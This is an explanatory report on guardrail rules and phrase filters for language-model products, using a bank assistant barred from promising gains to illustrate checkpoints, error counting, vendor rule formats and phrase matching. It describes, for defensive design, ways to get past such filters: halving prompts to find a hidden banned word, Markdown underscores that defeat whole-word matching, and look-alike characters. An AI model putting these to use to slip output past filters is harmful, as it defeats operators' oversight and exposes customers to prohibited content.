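# Guardrail rules and phrase filters for language models: criteria, actions and the limits of literal matching

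## What a guardrail is and where it sits

A guardrail is a check, separate from the language model, that inspects the text going into or coming out of the model and can intervene. Operators, the companies that build a model into their own products, store each guardrail as a rule about what to look for and, usually, what to do when it is found. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) mentions lists of banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, and second models that judge the output of the first. The simplest form is the phrase filter, which searches a text for the words and phrases on a blocklist and fires when it finds one. Google Cloud offers operators a blocklist that bars both the user and the AI system from using certain words.

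Microsoft uses "guardrail" for a named collection of controls, while other writers use it for a single check. The single check is the better unit for studying errors, because each check has its own errors.

### Why a trained model still needs outside checks

A language model takes in a text prompt and produces a text reply. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, describes large language models as generative AI that uses deep learning and very large collections of text to summarise, predict and write text. The model generates its reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of all the text before it. The prompt is usually longer than what the user typed, and can also include the operator's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and documents retrieved by a search.

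An operator can use the standing instructions to tell the model not to give certain kinds of reply. Microsoft, introducing a specification for controlling AI agents, calls such instructions useful but not enforceable. The model receives them in the same stream as the user's message, the retrieved documents and possibly text from an attacker, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the operator's instructions over someone else's.

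Training is the other safeguard inside the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests but do not claim that the training always works. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document and that AI training is "still far from perfect".

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared one language model with and without Jev, a filter that scores each prompt for harmfulness and blocks those that score too high. Without the filter, the model answered 349 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and 178 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, another test set. With the filter, it answered 2 from AdvBench and 15 from XSTest. This model refuses rather little on its own, and the gain would be smaller with a more cautious one because a filter can only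 stop what the model would otherwise have answered.

Operators would still need outside checks even if models were better trained, because much of what an operator wants to prevent is specific to that operator. The workplace messaging company Slack describes its guardrails as an additional layer on top of the safety measures in the models it uses. If an employee asks Slack's assistant to name the least productive coworker, the assistant declines. That rule is sensible for office software, but it would be odd to train it into every model. Slack also lets administrators tighten or switch off its content safety filters, which they could hardly do with a model's training. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) calls safety at least as much a property of the system as of the model.

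OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends layering several specialised guardrails rather than relying on one. Its example combines blocklists, character patterns and limits on message length with checks that themselves use language models. It also tells developers to keep ordinary security measures, such as access controls. A phrase filter used this way is one layer of several, so a fair assessment of it has to consider what it adds to the others.

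### A bank that must not promise gains

For example, a bank might have an assistant that answers customers' questions about savings and investment funds. The bank's one rule for the assistant is that it must not promise investment gains. To enforce the rule, the bank sets up a phrase filter with two blocklist entries, "guaranteed return" and "risk-free".

The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes a hypothetical bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies. Brokerage firms have a legal reason to control what their assistants say. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) restates that member firms may not make any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" statement in any communication, and that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote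 them. FINRA's rules bind its member broker-dealers, not banks in general, though a bank with a brokerage arm will know them well.

In the same notice, FINRA proposes a change that would probably make firms rely more on automatic checks. A qualified supervisor must now approve most communications to the retail public before a firm uses them. FINRA would let firms decide, based on risk, which ones need advance approval, but would keep the ban on promissory statements. It cites the speed and volume of AI-written messages as one difficulty with the current approval requirement.

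### One question, four checkpoints

The bank's assistant is an agent, a language model that can call tools, such as a database search, and works in a loop until it has a reply for the user. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building such systems, lets an operator place checks at four points in that loop. Microsoft calls them intervention points, but this report calls them checkpoints. A customer asks the assistant, "If I put $5,000 into your Income Fund, what will it be worth in a year?"

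The first checkpoint is the user input, where checks run before the agent processes the message. In Microsoft's example, a classifier looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. If the classifier finds one, the interaction halts before the message reaches the model. The customer's question is harmless, so it goes through.

To answer, the model needs the fund's record, so it proposes a tool call to search the bank's fund database, with the fund's name and a span of years as the arguments. Checks at the second checkpoint scan the call before the agent sends it to the tool. If the model had put hateful text into the search, to take Microsoft's example, the tool would not run and the agent would stop until the user wrote again.

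The database returns a fact sheet, and this tool response goes through the third checkpoint before the agent adds it to its memory. The checkpoint is meant to catch text inside a document that the model might mistake for an instruction, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The bank's own database is a fairly safe source, unlike a web page. If a blocking check fires here, the agent stops immediately and does not save the content that triggered it.

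The model then writes its answer, and the output checkpoint is the last chance to catch a bad one before the customer sees it. The bank could also run its blocklist on user input, but the filter matters most on the output because the bank has to prevent a promise made by the assistant.

Each checkpoint adds a delay, which Microsoft puts at roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. The exchange above would therefore take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds longer than an unchecked one, and each further use of a tool would add two more checks. Checks also cost money. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a simpler arrangement, with checks on the input and the response only. If the guardrail blocks the input, the operator pays for that check but not for the model. If it blocks the response, the operator pays for both checks and for the discarded response.

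Foundry's two tool checkpoints are a preview feature, available only for agents, and work only with tools that support moderation. An agent's guardrail fully replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If an operator sets checks only on the agent's input and output, Foundry doesn't scan anything that passes between the agent and its tools.

The part of the text a check covers also matters. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that an operator can mark the user's own words for checking and leave out the standing instructions, search results and conversation history. The bank would benefit from this option if it ever runs its blocklist on prompts, because a standing instruction never to promise a "guaranteed return" contains the banned phrase and would trigger the filter on every message.

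Microsoft's newer specification for agents has eight interception points. It adds to the four described above one before and one after each call to the model, and one each at the agent's start and shutdown. The check before the model call covers the full context the model will receive, which a check on user input does not. The original four are enough to follow the bank's phrase filter.

### Older filters

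Filtering text automatically is much older than language models. Internet forums and chat rooms ran word filters, scripts that scanned each post as a user submitted it and then covered offending words with asterisks, replaced them with milder ones or deleted the post. Some forum software overwrote the original word permanently, while other software changed only what readers saw. Administrators also used these scripts against spam links and vandals' nonsense posts. Spam filters moved suspect emails to a junk folder, and web filters on home or office networks blocked whole pages. These filters mostly screened text that came from other people, whereas an output guardrail screens the operator's own product, and the operator is responsible for whatever gets past it.

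### Counting the mistakes

Here are three replies that the bank's assistant might write.

- "The Income Fund offers a guaranteed return of 6% a year."
- "No investment is risk-free, and the value of this fund can fall."
- "You cannot lose money in this fund. Your $5,000 will have grown by next year, whatever the market does."

The filter correctly fires on the first reply. It also fires on the second, which is the sort of warning the bank wants its customers to read. It lets the third through, even though that reply is as plain a promise as the first.

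The second reply is a false positive, a permitted text on which the rule fires. The third is a false negative, a prohibited text on which it does not fire. Amer and colleagues point out that a guard can stop every forbidden output by blocking everything, or preserve every permitted one by passing everything. Doing both at once is difficult, so it takes two numbers to describe how well a filter works.

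Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 messages, of which 50 make a prohibited promise. The filter fires on 60 messages, and 30 of those make such a promise.

| | Filter fires | Filter does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Permitted | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are prohibited, here 30 / 60 = 50%, so half of the flags are false alarms. Recall is the share of prohibited messages that the filter flags, here 30 / 50 = 60%, so two in five prohibited promises reach a customer.

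Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly, is nearly useless here. The filter gets 30 + 920 = 950 messages right, or 95%. A filter that never fired would also get 950 right, because it would let through every permitted message, but its recall would be zero. Blocking everything would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

Precision also depends on how common prohibited messages are. The filter fires on 60% of prohibited messages and about 3.2% of permitted ones (30 of 950). If only 5 messages in 1,000 were prohibited, the same filter would catch 3 of them and raise about 31 false alarms. Recall would still be 60%, but precision would drop to about 9%.

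Published precision and recall figures therefore don't carry over to a live service without a new count. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, the filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* blocked 181 of the 200 unsafe prompts and 24 harmless ones, giving a recall of about 90% and a precision of about 88%. Nearly half of the prompts in that set are unsafe, a far larger share than any bank should expect from its customers, and this raises the precision. The harmless prompts are also unusually tricky, which lowers it.

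The fresh count is harder for recall than for precision. To estimate precision, the bank's staff can read the 60 flagged messages and count how many were promises. The 20 missed promises are among the 940 messages the filter did not flag, about one in every 47. The bank will only find them by reading a good sample of those messages or by hearing from a customer who believed one of the promises.

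## The parts of a guardrail rule

The bank's phrase filter reads the assistant's replies, looks for two phrases and withholds any reply that contains one of them. The bank could change where the filter reads, what it looks for or what happens next, and leave the other settings alone. A guardrail rule is therefore a triple (*k*, *f*, *a*):

- The checkpoint *k* is the point where the rule applies, such as user input or model output.
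- The criterion *f* is a function that takes a text and returns yes or no. The rule fires when the answer is yes.
- The action *a* is what the system does when the rule fires. Some systems let the operator leave it out.

In the bank's rule, the checkpoint *k* is the model output, the criterion *f*(*x*) is yes if the text *x* contains "guaranteed return" or "risk-free", and the action *a* is to block the reply. The criterion returns yes for "No investment is risk-free" whether the system blocks the reply, masks a word or logs the match. Changing the action can therefore change how much harm each mistake does, but not the 50% precision and 60% recall in the bank's count, which are properties of the criterion at that checkpoint.

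### Policies, instructions and detectors

The bank's policy forbids every way of promising gains, including wordings that nobody at the bank has thought of, but a computer can't run the policy as written. The rule is the bank's attempt at a version that a computer can run. False positives and false negatives are the cases where the policy and the rule disagree.

An instruction in the model's prompt doesn't give the bank a yes-or-no result to count or act on. But the same words can serve as a criterion if a second model applies them. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the reference page for its guardrails, describes a type of rule in which the operator writes a policy as a prompt and a language model judges whether the conversation violates it. The operator can include the assistant's own standing instructions in that prompt.

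A detector is the program that computes the criterion. Umbraco's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for a website content management system, distinguishes the detector from the criterion. Each rule names a detector and adds settings for it, such as the phrase to search for, so ten rules can use one detector with ten different phrases. Some detectors return a grade instead of a yes or no. Foundry's classifiers grade hateful or violent text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the operator's threshold turns the grade into a yes or no, so two operators can get different answers from the same classifier on the same text.

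### Where the form comes from

Database researchers were using rules with this structure in the 1980s. McCarthy and Dayal (1989), in *The Architecture Of An Active Data Base Management System*, described HiPAC, a project that proposed event-condition-action rules for databases that act by themselves. The event triggers a check, the condition is what the system checks, and the action is what it does if the condition holds.

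An ordinary database is passive and only runs the commands it receives. *Active Database Systems*, a 1999 survey by Paton and Díaz, gives the example of a railway that wants to add coaches to a train if too few seats are left a month before a holiday. With a passive database, the railway can put the check in every booking program, which duplicates the logic, or have a separate program check the seat count at intervals. Checking too often wastes computing time, and checking too rarely means the railway adds the coach after it has turned customers away. An active database stores the rule itself and applies it whenever a booking changes the seat count. Storing a guardrail as a rule outside the applications similarly lets operators change it in one place.

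Database rules also had a counterpart to blocking. Suppose someone tries to delete the record of an investor who still holds shares. An ordinary "do" rule lets the deletion go through and informs the system manager, while a "do instead" rule only informs the manager. A guardrail that blocks a reply works like "do instead", and one that only logs the reply works like "do".

Database rules and guardrail rules differ, though, in which parts are optional. Paton and Díaz describe rules with no event, which monitor a condition however it arises, and rules with no condition, which act on every event. In their account every rule has an action, and a database rule without one would be pointless. A guardrail rule can still be useful without an action because the operator may want to know how often the criterion is met.

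### Rules for agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, apply the same form to agents built on language models. AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules, plus software that checks them while the agent runs. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may later know other people called Bob, so this rule asks for confirmation when the recipient isn't a verified family member:

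```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event, here an attempted transfer. The check is a predicate, a test that returns true or false. The exclamation mark means "not". The last part is the enforcement, AgentSpec's name for the action.

An AgentSpec rule is a triple (η, P, E) of a triggering event, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcements. The rule fires when η occurs and *p*(*u*, τ) is true for every predicate *p* in P, where *u* is the user's request and τ is the record of the agent's states and actions so far. The criterion can therefore depend on more than one text. This matters when, for example, a robot is told to pour something, because whether that is harmful depends on what it is pouring onto.

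The grammar allows a rule with no predicates, which would fire on every event of its type, but requires at least one enforcement. There are four kinds:

- stop the agent
- ask the user whether to go on
- carry out a predefined action
- tell the language model which rule it broke and have it plan a different step

An operator who only wanted a record would have to write a logging action and invoke that.

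Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. One was a robot arm doing household tasks. Without the rules, it completed between 15% and 79% of the hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, and none in the tenth. With the rules, it completed no hazardous tasks, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Another agent, a self-driving system, obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios designed around violations.

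The researchers gave an agent that writes and runs programs 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. They report that the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs, but their counts add up to 422 attempts to run a program, and the rules fired on 333, or 79%. The rules never fired in two categories, because the agent had not written the bug that the instruction asked for. Without those categories the share is 91%, which is probably the source of the reported figure. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 through as harmless, which puts the precision at about 83%.

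The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained. The results are good evidence that the form can express many kinds of rule, but weaker evidence that such rules would catch a harm nobody had described in advance. A second experiment comes closer to testing this. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the risky cases for the programming agent and the robot, and the researchers tested them on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky programs. Some of the misses came from rules that recognised only the files and folders named in the examples, much as a blocklist would. One of the robot rules banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

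The paper reports 95.56% for the robot, calling it precision in one place and the share of risky cases stopped in another. That share is recall by the usual definition, but the paper gives recall as 70.96%, so it isn't clear what either number measures.

Checking predicates took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a typical run of the programming agent. A predicate can be fast because it checks for something simple. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses AgentSpec as a baseline with three default rules against destructive file deletion, sending data out with a web request, and access to system files. The failures it studies include an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal, which none of the three predicates checks for. The rule form allows a predicate for role drift, but someone has to write one that works.

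### Three ways to store a rule

Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft all let operators store guardrail rules, but they divide the triple differently. The AWS column below describes a single entry in the word filter of Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models.

| Part | Google guardrail | Bedrock word entry | Foundry control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Set within the criterion: phrase lists for user input, agent response or both | Separate switches for input and output | One or more of four points |
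| Criterion | One of six types; for phrases, a list and a match type | One word or phrase of up to 100 characters | A risk, with a severity level for some risks |
| Action | One of three, optional | `BLOCK` or `NONE`, separately for input and output, optional | Annotate, or annotate and block |
| Off switch | One for the whole guardrail | One for input, one for output | An "off" level for some risks, for approved customers |

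A rule in Google Cloud's format has exactly one of six types of criterion: a phrase filter, a language model's check for attacks in the prompt, a language model's check against a written policy, a set of safety classifiers, the operator's own code, or a supervisor that checks for faults such as a missing tool call. The format has no general field for the checkpoint. For phrase filters, the operator puts each phrase in a list that applies to user input, agent responses or both. There are no lists for tool calls or tool responses.

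In Bedrock, each blocked or recorded phrase has its own settings, and a list can hold up to 10,000 entries, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. The bank could block "guaranteed return" and only record "risk-free" within one guardrail. In Google's format, the bank would need two rules because all the phrases in a rule share an action.

In Foundry, the operator picks a risk, one or more checkpoints and a single action that applies at all of them. If the operator adds a control for a risk that already has one, they must choose in the portal whether to override the old one. Foundry's main list of risks doesn't include promised gains, so the bank would use a custom blocklist, which Microsoft lists among its filter categories.

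Switching a check off is different from giving it no action. According to *GuardrailWordConfig*, AWS's reference for a word entry, when the input switch is off, AWS doesn't check the input, charge for the check or include an entry in the results. When the input action is set to `NONE`, the check runs and the operator gets the result.

### When the operator gives no action

Google Cloud marks the action as optional and states no default, and none of the three available actions is to do nothing. It describes the phrase filter as a guardrail that "bans certain content from being used in the conversation", which suggests that a match stops the text even if the operator has set no action. That is a guess from one sentence, so an operator would need to test it before relying on it.

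AWS also marks both action fields as optional without stating a default. Blocking is the likelier default, first because AWS describes the entry's text as a word for the guardrail "to block". Second, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025), guardrails used to apply every policy to both inputs and outputs automatically. If a missing action now meant `NONE`, rules written in the older style could stop blocking even if no one had changed them.

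In Foundry, the operator chooses one action when setting up a control. For a model, the operator can choose to annotate, which returns the finding and leaves the text unchanged. Microsoft doesn't offer that choice for agents, where every control both annotates and blocks.

Omitting the action is therefore not a safe way to select detect-only mode, which only records matches. Where this mode is available, the operator should select it explicitly, using `NONE` in Bedrock or annotate in Foundry.

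AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends detect-only for testing a guardrail before it affects customers. In its example, the record shows that the violence filter detected violence in a text with low confidence and took no action. An operator who thinks the text is harmless can then make the filter less sensitive, rerun the test and turn on blocking once the results look right.

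AWS suggests using such a trial to look for both false positives and false negatives, but a record of matches can show only the false positives. If the bank ran its rule this way on the 1,000 messages counted earlier, customers would receive the 30 promises that a blocking rule would have stopped, so the bank would do better to start with invented conversations.

### What the user sees

The simplest action is to block the text and show a fixed message. A Bedrock guardrail has one message for blocked prompts and another for blocked responses, and AWS supplies default wording for operators who don't write their own. Google Cloud lets an operator write several replies and picks one at random. Umbraco's software instead stops and raises an error, so what the user sees depends on how the developer handles that error.

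Masking removes only the offending words. Bedrock can replace personal data with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, but it offers this only for sensitive information, not for its word filter. Umbraco's phrase and pattern rules can replace matched text with [REDACTED]. Its rules that use a language model as the detector cannot, because the model judges the text as a whole and doesn't locate the offending words. If an operator requests redaction for one of these rules, the system only logs a warning.

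Masking is suitable when the words themselves are the problem, such as a phone number or an insult. It would do little for the bank, because readers of "The Income Fund offers a [REDACTED] of 6% a year" would still see the figure, and most could guess what was masked.

A guardrail rule can also rewrite the text it flags. Roblox, an online gaming platform, used to replace forbidden text in players' chat with a row of hash marks. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announces that an AI system now rephrases some of these messages, starting with profanity. "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has changed. The original message still counts as a violation, and a player who keeps swearing faces the same penalties as before.

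Roblox says it rephrases messages because hash marks can make a useful message unreadable. In its example, a player warns a friend about a monster behind them but includes a swear word, so the friend sees only hash marks. Rephrasing is available only in chat within games, which is open to age-checked users in similar age groups and their trusted contacts. Roblox admits that the system won't always rephrase things perfectly, and it gives no error rate. It reports that in-game notices combined with time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%, but those experiments took place before rephrasing began, so they don't measure its quality.

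Rewriting is riskier when the problem is the meaning of the text. If a system deleted "guaranteed" from "a guaranteed return of 6% a year", the remaining text, "a return of 6% a year", would still be a promise. A better rewrite would have to change the claim, and the bank would then be relying on a second piece of generated text about an investment.

Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, its guide for operators, describes two further actions. One hands the conversation to another agent in the same application. The bank could send the customer to an agent that only quotes fact sheets, for example. The other has a language model generate a substitute reply from an instruction that the operator can edit, such as an instruction to explain that investments can fall in value. This reply can fit the customer's question better than a fixed message, but because a model generates it, it could also contain a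 promise.

"Warn" has two different meanings. In Umbraco, the text goes through unchanged and the system logs a warning for the operator, so the user notices nothing. Roblox sends its warnings to the player who broke the rule. When comparing products, it helps to check who receives the warning, because Umbraco's "warn" is really a detect-only action.

### Hiding the matched phrase

Boomi's *Creating guardrails*, a guide for companies that build agents on Boomi's platform, describes using the same message whichever guardrail fires. Boomi says this avoids indicating which word or phrase was responsible. A user who knows the word can get past the filter by leaving it out or spelling it differently.

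The operator does need to know what triggered the rule. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* describes the record that Bedrock returns for a match, which includes the matched word and whether the system blocked the text. If the operator's application passed that record to the user, the user would see the details that the fixed message is meant to hide.

Hiding the banned word only slows down a determined user. Suppose a filter blocks a 32-word prompt because of one word. The user can send half the prompt, see whether the filter blocks it, and keep halving whichever part contains the word. Five tries are enough to find it, since 2⁵ = 32. A phrase takes somewhat longer to find because a cut may split it. The method works less well against a filter on the output, such as the bank's, because the user doesn't control the wording of the reply.

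Secrecy also hurts people who mean no harm. A customer can't easily correct a message that the system refuses for no visible reason. Roblox makes the opposite choice for profanity because it wants players to learn the rules, and most players already know which word was the swear word. But few honest users would guess that a filter had blocked "guarantee", Boomi's own example of a word to filter, which a company might ban when its agent talks about prices.

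### Several rules at once

A blocklist uses any-match, so its criterion is met if any entry is present. AgentSpec's predicates use all-match, so one of its rules fires on a program only if the program both fetches content from an untrusted website and writes that content out. An operator who wants AgentSpec to act in either of two cases writes two rules.

The choice predictably changes the rule's error rates. For example, two criteria might each catch 60% of prohibited messages and wrongly fire on 3.2% of permitted ones, as the bank's filter does. If their errors are unrelated, a rule that fires when either criterion is met catches 1 − 0.4² = 84% of prohibited messages and fires on 1 − 0.968² = 6.3% of permitted ones. Requiring both lowers these rates to 0.6² = 36% and 0.1%. Real criteria tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the actual changes would be smaller.

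An exemption removes an item from what a rule covers. Google Cloud maintains its own list of sensitive words, and an operator who uses it can exempt up to 1,000 entries. An exemption works only if it matches an entry exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The word is then allowed everywhere, which helps a medical service that needs a term the list bans. But the bank couldn't use such an exemption to permit "No investment is risk-free" while still blocking "This fund is risk-free".

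According to the same Google Cloud page, attaching a rule that uses the sensitive-words list replaces the default filter for the agents concerned, and disabling the rule does not restore it. Operators who want no such filter can therefore attach the rule and disable it, but someone who disables the rule briefly for testing might not realize that the agents then have neither filter.

When two rules fire on the same text, their actions may conflict. For example, one rule might redact a customer's phone number in a reply while another blocks the whole reply because it contains a banned phrase. Umbraco resolves such conflicts with a fixed order in which block takes precedence over redact, and redact over warn, so it would block this reply. With an order like this, adding a rule can make the outcome stricter but never more lenient.

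Database designers had already faced the problem of several rules applying at once. Paton and Díaz use the term "conflict set" for the rules whose conditions hold at the same moment. Some database systems ran every rule in the set, one after another or in parallel, and others ran only one. Many let the user give each rule a priority in advance, since the order in which rules run can change the result. AgentSpec carries out every enforcement of every rule that fires.

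In Microsoft Foundry, a guardrail can be set on the model, the agent or a single request. An agent's own guardrail replaces the model's, and an agent without one inherits the model's. For direct calls to a model, a developer can also name a guardrail in the request, which overrides the model's for that call.

Replacement works differently from Umbraco's order of precedence. If a bank set up a blocklist on its model and then gave its agent a new guardrail against prompt injection, the blocklist would no longer apply to the agent unless the bank added it to the new guardrail too.

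### When the check itself breaks

A check can fail to return an answer, for instance because its language model is unavailable. When this happens, a rule that fails open lets the text through, and a rule that fails closed treats the text as though it met the criterion. Google Cloud has a setting for this on the two types of rule that rely on a language model's judgement. The check for attacks in the prompt fails closed unless the operator chooses otherwise. The phrase filter has no such setting, presumably because matching text against a list doesn't depend on a model's reply.

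Paton and Díaz report that most active databases abandoned the whole transaction if a rule raised an error, which amounts to failing closed. An alternative was to ignore that rule and continue with the others.

The bank can estimate the effects of each choice. Suppose its filter is down while the assistant writes 100 replies, 5 of which make a promise. A working filter would catch 3 of those 5 and wrongly stop about 3 permitted replies. If the filter fails open, 3 extra promises reach customers. If it fails closed, no promises reach them, but the bank withholds all 95 permitted replies, about 92 more than usual. A regulated firm might accept withholding every reply for ten minutes, but would probably want a human to take over if the fault lasted all day.

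Text can also get past a working check. Google Cloud's written-policy rule skips short messages unless an operator turns on the setting that includes them. Google doesn't say how short a message must be, but a reply of "Yes, guaranteed." could be short enough to be skipped. In Foundry, an operator can add a control for a risk that isn't yet supported for agents, but the control has no effect on the agent. A fail-closed setting wouldn't help in either case because neither is an error.

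### The bank's rule in Google's fields

In Google's format, the bank's rule could look like this:

```
{
  "displayName": "No promised gains",
  "enabled": true,
  "contentFilter": {
    "bannedContentsInAgentResponse": [
      "guaranteed return",
      "risk-free"
    ],
    "matchType": "WORD_BOUNDARY_STRING_MATCH"
  },
  "action": {
    "respondImmediately": {
      "responses": [
        { "text": "I can't answer that here. Please see the fund's fact sheet." }
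      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The name of the phrase list sets the checkpoint to the agent's response. The phrases and the match type, which here requires whole words, make up the criterion. The action is a fixed reply. Four messages go through the rule as follows:

| Message | Written by | Rule fires? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the Income Fund risk-free?" | Customer | No | The assistant receives the question |
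| "No, it is not risk-free. Its value can fall." | Assistant | Yes | The customer sees the fixed reply |
| "It has a guaranteed return of 6% a year." | Assistant | Yes | The customer sees the fixed reply |
| "Your $5,000 is certain to grow." | Assistant | No | The customer sees the promise |

The customer's question contains a banned phrase, but the list covers only the agent's responses. If the bank had put its phrases in the general list, `bannedContents`, the rule would also have fired on the question, and a customer could not have asked whether the fund was risk-free.

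The second message honestly answers that question, and the action makes the mistake worse. A customer who asks whether a fund is risk-free and gets a refusal may wonder what the bank is hiding. The bank could change the action to a generated substitute, instructed to state plainly that the fund can lose value. The criterion would still wrongly match the message, but the customer would get a useful answer.

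To catch the fourth message, the bank could add "certain to grow" to the list. Bedrock's console would also accept that phrase, since it allows up to three words, but it would not accept the four-word "You cannot lose money" from the bank's earlier examples.

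## When a phrase counts as present

The bank's rule fires when a reply "contains" a listed phrase. To apply the rule, software needs a definition of "contains" that settles whether "Guaranteed returns" matches "guaranteed return", whether "risk free" matches "risk-free", and whether a line break between the words makes a difference. Guardrail vendors define it differently, so the same blocklist can give different results on different platforms.

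### Four ways to match

The simplest definition is substring matching, which compares characters and nothing else. Let *x* be the text and *p* a phrase of *m* characters, and write *x*[*i*, *j*] for the characters of *x* from position *i* to position *j*. The text contains the phrase if there is a position *i* where

*x*[*i*, *i* + *m* − 1] = *p*

Google Cloud offers this as the match type `SIMPLE_STRING_MATCH`. It finds "guaranteed return" inside "guaranteed returns", which the bank would want, but also inside "unguaranteed return", because it ignores whatever comes before and after the phrase.

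Whole-word matching adds a condition at each end. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that gives every character in the world's writing systems a number, defines it as a matching sequence of characters with a word boundary on both sides. If *B*(*k*) means that a word boundary falls just before position *k*, the text contains the phrase if, for some *i*,

*x*[*i*, *i* + *m* − 1] = *p* and *B*(*i*) and *B*(*i* + *m*)

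Google's version is `WORD_BOUNDARY_STRING_MATCH`, the type in the bank's example rule. Its results depend on what counts as a boundary. According to *Keywords*, ByteChef's guide to the keyword filter on its platform for building automated workflows, a letter, digit or underscore directly before or after the keyword prevents a match. "Cat" is therefore present in "the cat sat" and "cat!" but not in "cats" or "category". ByteChef drops this condition at any end of the keyword that is punctuation, so "#promo" works as an entry. The filter also matches punctuation literally, so if a stray comma turns an entry into "risk-free,", the filter will find the phrase only where a comma follows it.

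The Unicode Consortium's more detailed default rules keep "can't" and "32.3" whole but break at hyphens, so "out-of-the-box" counts as four words. They break there because people searching for a word usually expect to find it inside hyphenated compounds too. Under these rules, a whole-word filter for "risk" would match "risk-free".

Both sets of rules count underscores as part of a word, so a whole-word filter on model output can miss a banned phrase with underscores around it. Language models often format their replies in Markdown, where those underscores put the phrase in italics. If the bank's assistant writes "\_guaranteed return\_", the customer sees the banned phrase in italics, but the filter doesn't fire because there is no word boundary before the "g".

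A regular expression is a compact notation for a set of strings. For example, this one covers the singular and the plural, with any amount of white space between the words:

```
guaranteed\s+returns?
```

Here `\s+` stands for one or more white-space characters, including line breaks, and `s?` for an optional "s". The text matches if some stretch *x*[*i*, *j*] belongs to *L*(*r*), the set of strings that the expression *r* describes. The notation can also express a word boundary, usually as `\b`, so an operator can write a whole-word rule as a regular expression.

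Google applies one match type to all the phrases in a rule. Microsoft lets the operator set each blocklist item as either a regular expression or an exact match, and allows up to 1,000 characters per item. Even a plain phrase can match differently as a regular expression, because some ordinary characters have a special meaning there. A full stop stands for any single character, so the item "6.5%" would also match "645%".

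The fourth method compares words instead of characters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are roughly its words and punctuation marks, and does the same to the phrase. Call the text's tokens *t*[1], *t*[2] and so on, and the phrase's tokens *q*[1] to *q*[*m*]. The text contains the phrase if there is an *i* such that

*a*(*t*[*i* + *j* − 1]) = *a*(*q*[*j*]) for every *j* from 1 to *m*

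The function *a* picks out the property to compare. In *PhraseMatcher*, a tool in the open-source text-processing library spaCy, *a* returns the token exactly as it appears by default. A filter for "guaranteed return" would therefore miss "Guaranteed return" at the start of a sentence. The operator can set *a* to return the lower-case form instead, so that the filter ignores capitalization.

Token matching depends on how the program splits the text. A phrase that runs across a line break will match if the program discards white space, but not if it keeps the line break as a token. Hyphens can also be separate tokens. Stack Abuse's *Python for NLP*, a tutorial, handles them with a spaCy pattern that allows any number of punctuation marks between the words. A pattern of this form for "risk" and "free" would match both "risk-free" and "risk free", but it would also match "We can't remove the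 risk. Free advice is available at any branch", because a full stop is a punctuation mark.

One product can switch between these methods automatically. GDP Labs' *Phrase Matcher Engine* describes a guardrail that uses spaCy's matcher if the operator has enabled it, and a regular expression if spaCy fails to start. An operator with two servers might then have the same blocklist matched by different criteria on each. GDP Labs also suggests banning "sk-" to catch API keys, the passwords that programs use for online services, because some keys start with those characters. Under plain substring matching, "sk-" is also present in "risk-free" and "desk-based".

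AWS describes its word filter as "exact match" but doesn't define the term, so the filter might match whole words or substrings, and it might or might not be case-sensitive. Google has a switch for ignoring accents but none for capitals, and doesn't state whether its phrase lists are case-sensitive. On either platform, the bank should test the filter with a few strings before relying on it. On Microsoft's platform, it should wait about five minutes before testing, because a new blocklist item takes that long to take effect.

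### Matching what readers see

Readers recognise a word by how it looks, whereas a computer compares the numbers that stand for its characters. Text that looks the same, or nearly the same, can consist of different numbers. Normalisation rewrites text into a standard form before matching, so that strings that readers would take for the same phrase become identical. These are the usual steps, with ⏎ marking a line break:

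| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode compatibility form | ｒｉｓｋ-free (wide letters) | risk-free |
| Case folding | Guaranteed RETURN | guaranteed return |
| Accent removal | guarantéed return | guaranteed return |
| Look-alike replacement | rіsk-free (Cyrillic і) | risk-free |
| White space | guaranteed⏎return | guaranteed return |
| Hyphens | risk-free | risk free |

The filter has to apply the same steps to its blocklist. If it removed hyphens only from the text, the entry "risk-free" would never match.

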